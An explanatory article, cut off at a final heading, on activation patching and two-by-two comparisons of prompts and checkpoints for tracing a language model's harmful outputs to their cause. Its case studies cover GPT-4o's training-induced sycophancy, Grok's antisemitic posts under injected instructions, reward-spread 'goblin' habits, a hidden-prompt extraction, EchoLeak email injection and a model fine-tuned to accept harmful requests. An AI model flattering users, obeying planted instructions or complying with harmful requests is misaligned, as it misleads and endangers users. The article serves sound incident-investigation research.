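# Using activation patching to tell whether a harmful output came from the prompt or from the model

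## The question an investigator asks after a harmful output

Activation patching is a technique for tracing a neural network's output to the internal states that produce it. The experimenter runs a language model on two different inputs, or two versions of the model on one input, copies an internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Researchers first used it on language models to study gender bias and factual recall, among other topics. It can also help when a deployed model produces something harmful and whoever has to fix it needs to know whether the prompt caused the harm, a change in the model caused it, or the harm required both.

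Developers have sometimes answered that question in public, mostly from logs, training records and trial changes to the prompt.

### Causes that developers have named

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem came from training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback.

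Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began moving users back to the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In between, people wrongly blamed the system prompt for the model's flattery. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found "an antidote". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden prompt, which he compared with the later one. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published the difference between the prompts. The old one told the model to match the user's vibe, and the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison later added a correction: OpenAI had confirmed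 that the vibe phrase was not the cause, other observers reported that the phrase was much older than the bug, and the new prompt was a stopgap. An instruction that was already in the prompt before the update cannot by itself explain why the flattery began in late April. And since the swap removed one instruction and added another, even a sharp drop in flattery would not have shown which edit caused it.

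xAI traced its own incident to the instructions around the model. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler on X. xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, put the start at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before, when an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of deprecated instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions (an ablation removes a part to see what changes) and settled on three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes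 "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had given a different account on 9 July, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a property of the model. The two accounts are compatible. By xAI's own description, the three lines made Grok echo any extremist views already in the thread, so the harm required the instructions, the hostile posts and a model that would go along with both. The ablations are decent evidence that the harm depended on those lines in that model, but xAI described no trial of the same lines with an older Grok model. The word "deprecated" suggests that the lines had once been in ordinary use, perhaps without such results, in which case a later change in the model may also have contributed.

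The best documented of these cases is also the least harmful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found the mentions concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", a personality users could select, which put a playful system prompt before the conversation. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as elsewhere, so anyone who had only the production logs would have blamed the prompt.

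OpenAI also had the training records. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with creature words above answers without them. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concluded that a habit rewarded under one persona had spread to the rest, probably with help from model-written answers that were reused in later training. This is a good circumstantial case, but OpenAI reported no run that repeated the training without the reward, which would have settled the question.

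OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and other creatures fell. But GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with Nerdy. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, which suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction as a ban on mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are plainly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want the mentions back.

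A fix can therefore work without identifying the cause. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, until it accepted 100% of the harmful requests in a test, up from 0%, so the cause was certainly the training. A system prompt that told the trained model to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%. An investigator who saw only that drop might well blame the original prompt, because changing the wording removed about three quarters of the harm. The opposite mistake is also possible. Under a malicious system prompt, the untrained model accepted 76.1% of the requests, and a developer who then trained it to resist such prompts would be changing the weights to fix a harm that the prompt had triggered.

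### How a language model turns a prompt into a reply

To look for the cause inside the model, an investigator has to know what can be copied. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *PatchLens*. Before a conversation reaches the model, software puts it into a fixed format called a chat template, whose marker tokens show where the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. The *incident prompt* is that whole sequence, including the system prompt, template and earlier turns, up to the point where the harmful output starts. A *benign comparison prompt* is a copy changed as little as possible to remove one suspected cause.

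The model converts each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back in. For token position $i$ and layer $l$, a typical design computes

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. The vector $h$ is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An activation is any such internal value at a given layer and position in a given run. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the row, and the process repeats.

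Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. Because earlier positions never depend on later ones, their keys and values stay the same as the reply grows, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. A system prompt can affect the fortieth word of a reply only through these stored keys and values or through the words the model has already generated. If an experimenter alters the residual stream at a prompt position after the model has filled the cache, the reply does not change, because later tokens still use the old keys and values.

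All of these computations use the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The *incident checkpoint* is the one that produced the harm, and the *earlier checkpoint* is an older version from the same training line. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback replaced the incident checkpoint with the earlier one.

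### Activation patching in three runs

Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with landmarks. In the source run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". In the target run it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". For the third run the experimenter feeds in the Colosseum prompt again, but at one site (a chosen layer, component and token position) overwrites the activation with the one saved from the source run:

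$$h_{i}^{(l)}[\text{target}] \leftarrow h_{j}^{(l)}[\text{source}]$$

Positions $i$ and $j$ must correspond in meaning, but their indices can differ because the two names may split into different numbers of tokens. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the altered state. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the Colosseum prompt.

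In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the copied state came from layer 20 at the token "Tower", and the model switched to "Paris". They had also inspected that state with the logit lens, which translates an intermediate state into the tokens closest to it. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Only intervening on a state, rather than reading it, shows what the model does with it.

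A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues take it to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere. This is a little hasty, because the copied state may carry the information but be outweighed by the unpatched rest of the Colosseum prompt. Partly for this reason, researchers usually test patches across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. They also keep the prompts in each pair as similar as possible, because a patch transfers everything in the copied state, and a source prompt about boiling eggs would change much more than the city.

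An incident investigator can run a *sufficiency test*, which copies a state from a harmful run into a harmless one to see whether the harm appears, or a *reliance test*, which copies a state from the harmless run into the harmful one to see whether the harm disappears. The two runs may use different prompts on the same checkpoint or the same prompt on different checkpoints.

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), setting neurons and attention heads to the values they would have had under a different prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues added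 noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restored internal states to find which ones brought back the right answer.

### What has to survive the incident, and who has it

An investigator can study the activations behind a harmful output even if nobody recorded them at the time. Running the same weights on the same tokens reproduces the activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. But the investigator cannot recreate the input, so they need a record of it.

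| What to keep | Why patching needs it | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens of the incident prompt and the reply, template included | One altered marker or space can shift every later position | The developer, or a company that runs the model in its own product; a user usually has only the visible text |
| Tool results and the state of files | They form part of the prompt for everything the model wrote afterwards | Whoever ran the agent; sometimes only the user |
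| Sampling settings: temperature, random seed, exact version | They allow a rerun of the reply and an estimate of how often the harm recurs | The developer or the company running the model |
| Weights of the incident checkpoint and of an earlier one | Without both, no comparison between checkpoints is possible | The developer alone, unless it has released both |
| A way to read and overwrite internal states | This is the patch itself | The developer, or anyone who runs an open model |

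Much of this matches what Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend for investigations in general in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They want incident reports to give the exact model version, temperature and seeds, and developers to keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, along with a log of what changed in each new version. A change log can show that an update came before the harm, but patching requires running the earlier checkpoint, so developers need to keep that too.

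Limits on data retention can hinder the investigation. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days but took months to notice the goblin habit. Under a 30-day limit, the first conversations that showed the habit would have been deleted long before anyone connected it with a reward signal.

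Agents that use tools are harder to replay than chatbots. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which addresses the separate question of why a model took a harmful action, sets the minimum record as a transcript of the messages and snapshots of the file system. It calls replicability "far from given" because the agent may have used live services that have since changed. Patching avoids part of this problem because the investigator can recompute the incident run using the text each tool returned, without running the tools again. But if the agent would have taken a different step under the benign comparison prompt, there is no record of what the tool would have returned. The post suggests that a second language model could simulate such results, and the investigator would then have to check whether the simulation had changed the outcome.

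Outsiders seldom have activity logs or system details. Public incident databases contain neither, because they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden text in an email could make the assistant disclose private data. They could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. For severe incidents, they propose secure access programmes in which investigators would work on the developer's premises or through a special interface to the model's internals.

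Outside investigators can do much more with open models than with closed ones. PatchLens runs in a browser on shared research servers, and people with no background in machine learning have used it to patch research-scale models. Outsiders who study a closed model through its ordinary interface get only text back. They can compare its replies to different prompts, and they can compare versions of the model while the developer still offers the older one.

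## Comparing two prompts and two checkpoints before opening the model

An investigator can learn a lot about the source of a harmful output by comparing replies, provided they change the prompt and the checkpoint one at a time. If a developer ships a new model together with a new system prompt and harmful replies then become more common, logs from before and after the update cannot show which change was responsible.

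*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with two simulated agents that had to fetch a reward pill from one arm of a T-shaped maze. In the ordinary mazes, the pill was on the left whenever the floor was sand and on the right whenever it was grass, and both agents fetched it in about 99% of runs. Déletang and colleagues then switched the pill to the other arm in randomly chosen runs without changing the floor. When the pill was on the left, one agent still went left 99.6% of the time, but the other did so only 53.6% of the time. The agent that failed had trained only in mazes where the floor matched the pill's position, and it had learned to follow the floor. More runs in the ordinary mazes could not have revealed this, because following the floor also led to the pill there.

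### The four combinations

To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the checkpoint, an investigator needs four rates of harmful output, one for each combination of prompt and checkpoint. Each rate is written $Y_{pc}$, where $p$ is 1 for the incident prompt and 0 for the benign comparison prompt, and $c$ is 1 for the incident checkpoint and 0 for the earlier one.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Incident checkpoint |
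|---|---|---|
| Benign comparison prompt | $Y_{00}$ | $Y_{01}$ |
| Incident prompt | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{11}$ |

The rate can come from many sampled replies to one prompt, or from one reply to each of many similar requests. Either way, the same requests should go through all four cells. Production logs do not meet this condition. People who chose ChatGPT's Nerdy personality may well have asked different questions from other users, which could explain some of the gap in goblin mentions.

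Medical researchers use this design, which they call a factorial trial, to test two treatments at once. Three quantities follow from the four rates:

$$\text{prompt effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

$$\text{checkpoint effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The prompt effect is how far harm falls if only the prompt changes, and the checkpoint effect is how far it falls if only the checkpoint changes. The interaction is the prompt effect on the incident checkpoint minus the prompt effect on the earlier one. This follows the form that *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives for two treatments. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) explains that a positive interaction means the two factors together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means they do less.

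Four patterns deserve names:

| Verdict | Where the harm appears | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-caused | With the incident prompt, on either checkpoint | Changing the prompt |
| Model-caused | On the incident checkpoint, with either prompt | Going back to the earlier checkpoint |
| Jointly caused | Only with the incident prompt on the incident checkpoint | Either change |
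| Overdetermined | Everywhere except with the benign prompt on the earlier checkpoint | Only both changes together |

If harmful outputs are common in all four combinations of prompt and checkpoint, the cause is something that both prompts or both checkpoints share, and the investigator needs a different comparison.

Real tables are seldom this clean. The interaction is the least certain number in them because it combines the sampling errors of all four rates. With 100 independent runs per cell, its standard error can reach 10 percentage points. Walter and Belo note that factorial trials often have too few patients to detect interactions. Running a model again costs much less than enrolling another patient, so an investigator can usually fix this problem by adding runs.

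"Model-caused" here means "caused by whatever changed between these two checkpoints". If an older Grok model would have written the same posts when given the three lines that xAI blamed, we would class the harm as prompt-caused using the table, even though a model better at resisting such instructions would not have written them. The result also depends on how old the earlier checkpoint is. Goblin mentions rose with GPT-5.1 and again with GPT-5.4, so comparing GPT-5.4 only with GPT-5.1 would miss the first rise.

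Halpern and Pearl (2005) accept this kind of relativity in *Causes and Explanations*, which gives a formal definition of causation. Under their definition, a causal claim is true or false only within a chosen causal model of the situation, and two closely related models can give opposite answers. They see this as a strength because people who disagree about causes can instead debate which model represents the case better. For an incident, that debate is largely about the benign comparison prompt.

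### One fine-tuned model, three comparisons

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B shows how much depends on that choice. They fine-tuned the model to accept harmful requests and tested it before and after, each time with no system prompt, with the safety prompt that told it to refuse such requests, and with the malicious prompt that told it to accept everything.

The six resulting acceptance rates allow three comparisons. In each, the fine-tuned model serves as the incident checkpoint and the original model as the earlier checkpoint. Rates are in percent and effects are in percentage points.

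| | Malicious prompt against none | No system prompt against safety prompt | Malicious prompt against safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident prompt, fine-tuned model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Incident prompt, original model | 76.1 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Benign prompt, fine-tuned model | 100 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Benign prompt, original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt effect | 0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Checkpoint effect | 23.9 | 100 | 23.9 |
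| Interaction | −76.1 | +73.8 | −2.3 |

When the fine-tuned model accepts a harmful request under the malicious prompt, deleting the prompt changes nothing, and reverting to the original model prevents less than a quarter of the harm. Either the prompt or the fine-tuning alone is nearly enough to cause the harm, so the harm is close to overdetermined.

If an incident had no system prompt, we can compare it with the safety prompt. The original model never accepts, so the harm would not have occurred without the fine-tuning. Adding a safety instruction would have prevented about three quarters of the harm, so the fine-tuning and the missing instruction are close to being joint causes.

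The third comparison returns to the incident with the malicious prompt but uses the safety prompt as the benign one. The interaction almost vanishes, and the prompt effect rises from 0 to 73.8 points, even though the incident is the same. An investigator can therefore correctly report that the prompt made no difference when the comparison deletes the malicious prompt, or that it made most of the difference when the comparison replaces it with the safety prompt.

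Neither benign prompt is a minimal edit of the malicious one. The malicious prompt and the safety prompt both tell the model to answer every request with a single word, ACCEPT or REFUSE. Deleting the malicious prompt therefore removes this format rule along with the order to accept everything, and replacing it with the safety prompt adds an order to refuse. A closer match would keep the one-word rule and drop only the order to accept everything. Even then, a different wording of the same prompt might give a different rate. Zhao and colleagues also do not state how many requests they used or how they scored replies given without a system prompt, so the small interaction of −2.3 points could easily be noise.

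### Splitting the credit

Managers and regulators may want a single figure for how much of the harm to put down to each factor. One standard way to get it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. The calculation adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. With a prompt and a checkpoint there are only two orders, so the prompt's share is

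$$\phi_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{01})\right]$$

and the checkpoint gets the rest of the total rise, $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$.

Compared with no prompt, the malicious prompt raises acceptance from 0 to 76.1% when it is added before fine-tuning, but has no effect when added after. Averaging these two contributions attributes 38 percentage points to the prompt and 62 to the model. When no prompt is compared with the safety prompt, the prompt's contributions are 0 and 73.8 points, so the average attributes 37 points to the prompt and 63 to the model.

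The two splits are almost identical, though the incidents call for different responses. In the first incident, changing the prompt would have prevented none of the harm, and a rollback would have prevented about a quarter. In the second, changing the prompt would have prevented about three quarters, and a rollback would have prevented all of it. The splits match because each factor is given half of the interaction, whatever its sign. The prompt's share is 76.1 minus half of 76.1 in the first incident, or about 38, and 0 plus half of 73.8 in the second, or about 37.

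Walter and Belo warn about the same problem in trials. Analysts usually average a treatment's effect over patients who did and did not receive the other treatment, but this average can mislead if the treatments interact. For two factors, it is exactly the Shapley calculation. The equal split also doesn't protect against a poor choice of comparison prompt. When the malicious prompt is compared with the safety prompt, the equal split assigns 75 points to the prompt and 25 to the model.

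### Rates and log-odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose harm occurs in 1% of runs with the benign prompt on the earlier checkpoint, in 10% when only the prompt or only the checkpoint is changed, and in 40% when both are changed. On the scale of rates, the interaction is 40 − 10 − 10 + 1 = +21 percentage points, so the prompt and the checkpoint seem to reinforce each other.

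The odds of harm are the number of harmful runs divided by the number of harmless ones. They start at 1 to 99, and each factor alone multiplies them by 11, raising them to 1 to 9. If adding the second factor multiplied the odds by 11 again, they would be 11 to 9, a rate of 55%, but the actual rate is 40%. The same data therefore show a negative interaction of about −0.6 when measured in log-odds, where multiplying odds becomes adding.

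*Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, notes that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. The exception is when a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in the other, because that difference remains when the scale changes. A prompt that made the incident checkpoint more harmful and the earlier one less harmful would be such a case. Otherwise, "no interaction" is always a claim about a particular scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two factors both affect an outcome, the size of one factor's effect must vary with the other factor on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

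Plain rates are better for deciding what to fix. Bulbulia recommends the additive scale for most policy questions because it measures differences in outcomes, which here are harmful replies prevented. *Annual Research Review* favors a multiplicative model when the question is about mechanism and the factors act at successive stages. For example, to produce a harmful reply, the model might first have to treat a request as permitted and then answer it in usable detail. If a prompt doubled the chance of the first step and a training change doubled the chance of the second, the rate of harmful replies would quadruple, even though neither changed the other's effect.

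Log-odds are also infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, as four of the six rates in the Qwen experiment are. Adding 0.5 to both the harmful and harmless counts makes the log-odds finite, but the result then depends on how many requests the experimenters ran. Patching experiments often measure outputs in logits or log-probabilities, so an interaction found inside a model may not match the one in the table of rates.

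### Rollbacks and the but-for test

We can use the rate $Y_{10}$, from the incident prompt on the earlier checkpoint, to answer whether a rollback would have prevented the harm, without any patching. This is a version of the lawyers' question of whether a harm would have happened but for some act. In the sycophancy episode, the observers who pointed out that the "vibe" instruction was older than the flattery were informally estimating this rate.

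The probability of necessary causation puts a number on the but-for question. It is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both did occur. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* uses it to study caribou deaths, and it can also be applied to AI incidents. Under the malicious prompt, the fine-tuned model accepted every request and the original model accepted 76.1%, so the probability of necessary causation for the fine-tuning is 23.9%.

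When the incident checkpoint fails only some of the time, the failure rates usually give a range for how many failures a rollback to the earlier checkpoint would have prevented. Suppose the incident checkpoint gives harmful replies to 60 of 100 requests, the earlier checkpoint gives them to 20 of the same 100, and each checkpoint always gives the same reply to the same request. At most 20 of the 60 failures could also have occurred on the earlier checkpoint. A rollback would have prevented at least 40 of the 60, or two thirds, and perhaps all 60 if the earlier checkpoint failed on different requests. Comparing the two checkpoints' replies to each request would give the exact number.

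The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as often happened with the malicious prompt. For 76.1% of the requests, the fine-tuned model would have accepted without the prompt, and the original model would have accepted with it. Neither factor passes the test for those requests, although removing both would have prevented the harm every time. A developer who tried each fix separately and saw little or no improvement could conclude that neither the prompt nor the training mattered.

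Halpern and Pearl discuss the same structure using two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Each match is a but-for cause if the forest burns only when both fall, but neither is a but-for cause if one match is enough. Their definition counts each match as a cause in both scenarios, because it lets us ask whether one match would have mattered if the other had not fallen. The corresponding question for the malicious prompt is whether it matters on the original model, where it raises acceptance by 76.1 points.

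Halpern's later definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets the analyst hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. If either of two fire-starters would have been enough, the pair is the cause and each member is only part of it. If the fire needs both, each is a cause. This version suits an incident report better because it separates overdetermined harms from jointly caused ones, which call for different fixes. The two definitions differ over what counts as a "cause", but both start from the same four outcomes, and a developer can act on those without choosing a definition.

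### Two routes to the same harm

The four rates don't show how a particular harmful reply came about. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, separates the questions "what if?" and "why does it happen?", and we can answer only the first from a table of rates. The fine-tuned model accepts 100% of requests under the malicious prompt, and that rate would be the same whether the model was following the instruction, acting on a trained habit that would have produced the same reply under any neutral prompt, or doing some of both.

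Philosophers use the term preemption for cases where two routes could each have produced an outcome but only one did, because something stopped the other from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats preemption and overdetermination as the two standard test cases for a theory of causes. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The two children look identical in a table of who threw and whether the bottle broke. To distinguish them, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. He then holds "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, no, and imagines that Suzy had not thrown. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause, and no similar step makes Billy's throw one.

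A language model's activations can serve as those added variables. Halpern's procedure changes one suspected cause while holding an intermediate fact at its actual value. An experimenter can do nearly the same by changing the prompt and copying in a state saved from the incident run. Zhao and colleagues used patching to show that some of the habits they trained into models depend more on states at the system prompt, and others more on states at the markers that open the reply. Two models could differ in this way and still have the same harm rates. An experimenter also can't tell from the rates whether the prompt and the training act through separate internal routes or meet in one.

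The choice of what to measure inside the model can still affect the verdict. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. If the analyst adds a single variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause, even though the physical facts are symmetrical. An investigator who looks for just one internal route risks the same mistake. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) proposes the sensible default of treating a possible cause as preempted only when independent evidence supports that. For the malicious prompt, this means holding both the prompt and the fine-tuning responsible until an internal comparison shows that one of them was inactive.

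## Measuring a harmful completion

In the landmark example, a successful patch changed one word, from "Rome" to "Paris". A harmful reply can run to hundreds of tokens, each drawn at random by the software. Before patching, an experimenter must choose a number to compare with and without the patch. It can be the model's preference at one token, the probability it gives to the whole logged reply, or the share of new replies that a grader judges harmful.

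### Three ways to score a patch

The *harm margin* compares two possible next tokens:

$$M = \operatorname{logit}(t_h) - \operatorname{logit}(t_s)$$

Here $t_h$ is the first token of a harmful continuation and $t_s$ is the first token of a harmless one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion exponentiates each score and divides it by the same total, so $M$ also equals $\log P(t_h) - \log P(t_s)$. If a harmful reply would begin with "Sure" and a refusal with "Sorry", an $M$ of −4 means that the model is about 55 times as likely to begin with "Sorry" as with "Sure".

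To score the whole logged reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the experimenter feeds the reply's own tokens back in, whatever the model would have preferred, and adds up their log-probabilities:

$$S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Teacher forcing scores a fixed reply by feeding its tokens to the model instead of letting the model generate its own. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of how models read values off bar charts, uses it because a number can span several tokens. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) subtracts the score of a reply that people disliked from the score of one they preferred. For an incident, the corresponding difference is $S(y_h) - S(y_s)$, where $S$ is a reply's score, $y_h$ is the logged harmful reply and $y_s$ is a harmless reply to the same request.

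The third option is to let the model write $n$ new replies with the patch in place and have a person or another model grade them:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g\big(y^{(k)}\big)$$

The grade $g$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, so its average estimates the same kind of rate as those in the four cells of the table of prompts and checkpoints.

Experimenters often convert a margin into the share of the gap that a patch closes:

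$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{target}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it moved the target run all the way to the source run. Values can fall outside that range. When the two runs start with nearly equal margins, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little.

### When the measures disagree

This invented example has three patches into a harmful run. In it, the reply can open in only two ways, and the opening determines whether the reply is harmful.

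| Effect of the patch | Harm margin | Log-probability of the logged reply | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the harmful opening from 99% to 1% | −9.2 | −4.6 | −98 points |
| Cuts the harmful opening from 99.99% to 99% | −4.6 | −0.01 | −1 point |
| Leaves the opening alone but makes each of 300 later tokens 5% less likely | 0 | −15.4 | 0 |

The last patch changes only the style, yet it lowers the log-probability of the logged reply more than three times as much as the patch that nearly eliminates the harm. The logged reply is one of a vast number of possible wordings, and a patch can make that wording less likely while leaving the model just as harmful. Subtracting the log-probability of a harmless reply helps if the two replies are similar in style and length. Examining each token's log-probability separately also helps, because the terms after a harmful opening mostly measure how readily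 the model continues a harmful text rather than whether it would start one.

The second patch removes half of the model's initial preference for the harmful opening, but the log-probability and the rate would show little of this. In a more extreme case from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 logits but changes its log-probability by only 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They recommend continuous measures such as the margin for finding relevant sites, because several sites may each contribute too little to change the answer. Pass-or-fail measures are better suited to confirming a finding later.

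The margin can rise even if the model has become no more likely to produce harmful output. A patch that damages the model makes its predictions more uniform, which raises a margin of −4 towards 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two tokens separately. If the margin rose only because "Sorry" became less likely, the experimenter should sample replies before claiming that the patch produced harm. A model can also write "Sure" and then give harmless advice.

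*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the source of the preference for margins over probabilities. It repeated earlier patching experiments with different metrics, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. One experiment had GPT-2 XL recall facts about a named subject and compared the effect of patching at the last token of the name with the effect at its middle tokens. When the prompts were disrupted by swapping in another name, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large measured in logit difference. With random noise instead of a name swap, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of metric decided which tokens looked more important.

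Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can hide components that work against an answer. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", although two of its attention heads are known to work against that answer. In the disrupted run, the probability of "Mary" was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two heads was missed. Logit difference detected both. An incident investigator who measures probability is likely to have the same problem, because the probability of a harmful completion often starts near zero under a benign prompt. They could easily overlook the states that suppress the harmful completion.

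### Choosing where to measure

Computing a margin requires a position and a pair of tokens. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, picks them with a *first-divergence rule*. The experimenter gives two checkpoints the same prompt and compares their most likely next tokens. If the tokens match, the experimenter appends that token to the text and compares again. The first position where they differ is the one to score, using those two tokens as the pair. Both checkpoints have processed the same text up to that point, so the difference in their predictions comes from the weights.

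The first disagreement between the checkpoints may be unusual, so Zhou compared it with others. Zhou joined the early layers of one checkpoint to the late layers of another and measured the resulting interaction. At randomly chosen later disagreements in the same replies, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first. When Zhou scored the tokens they would later disagree on at positions before the checkpoints disagreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. Using the first disagreement therefore overstates the effect at a typical one, but the choice of words alone doesn't explain the effect.

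Zhou also scored longer continuations with teacher forcing. After eight tokens, the interaction had grown from 1.50 to 2.71. Some prompts dropped out, but the interaction for the remaining prompts had started even lower, at 1.17. Shuffled continuations still gave 0.87, so part of the longer score may have little to do with the continuation's content.

Zhou tested whether one token affects the rest of a reply, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the first point where the fine-tuned and base models' tokens differed in content, Zhou forced one token or the other, let the fine-tuned model finish, and graded only the text after the forced token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 74.9% of 1,120 problems with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's, a gain of 3.2 points (95% interval 0.5 to 5.8). Tulu, another model fine-tuned from the same base, gained 2.5 points (0.5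 to 4.5) on 1,243 problems.

These gains are small, and a model probably recovers from an odd word more easily in a mathematics solution than in a refusal. An investigator can run the same check directly by forcing each token in turn, letting the incident checkpoint finish, and grading what follows. If the harm rate barely changes, the margin at that token is a poor proxy for harm.

The rule follows each checkpoint's most likely tokens, but a deployed model samples its tokens, so the most likely ones may never produce the harmful content. In that case, the investigator can feed the logged reply through both checkpoints and look for the first token that is much more likely under the incident checkpoint than under the earlier one.

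### Chance as a third cause

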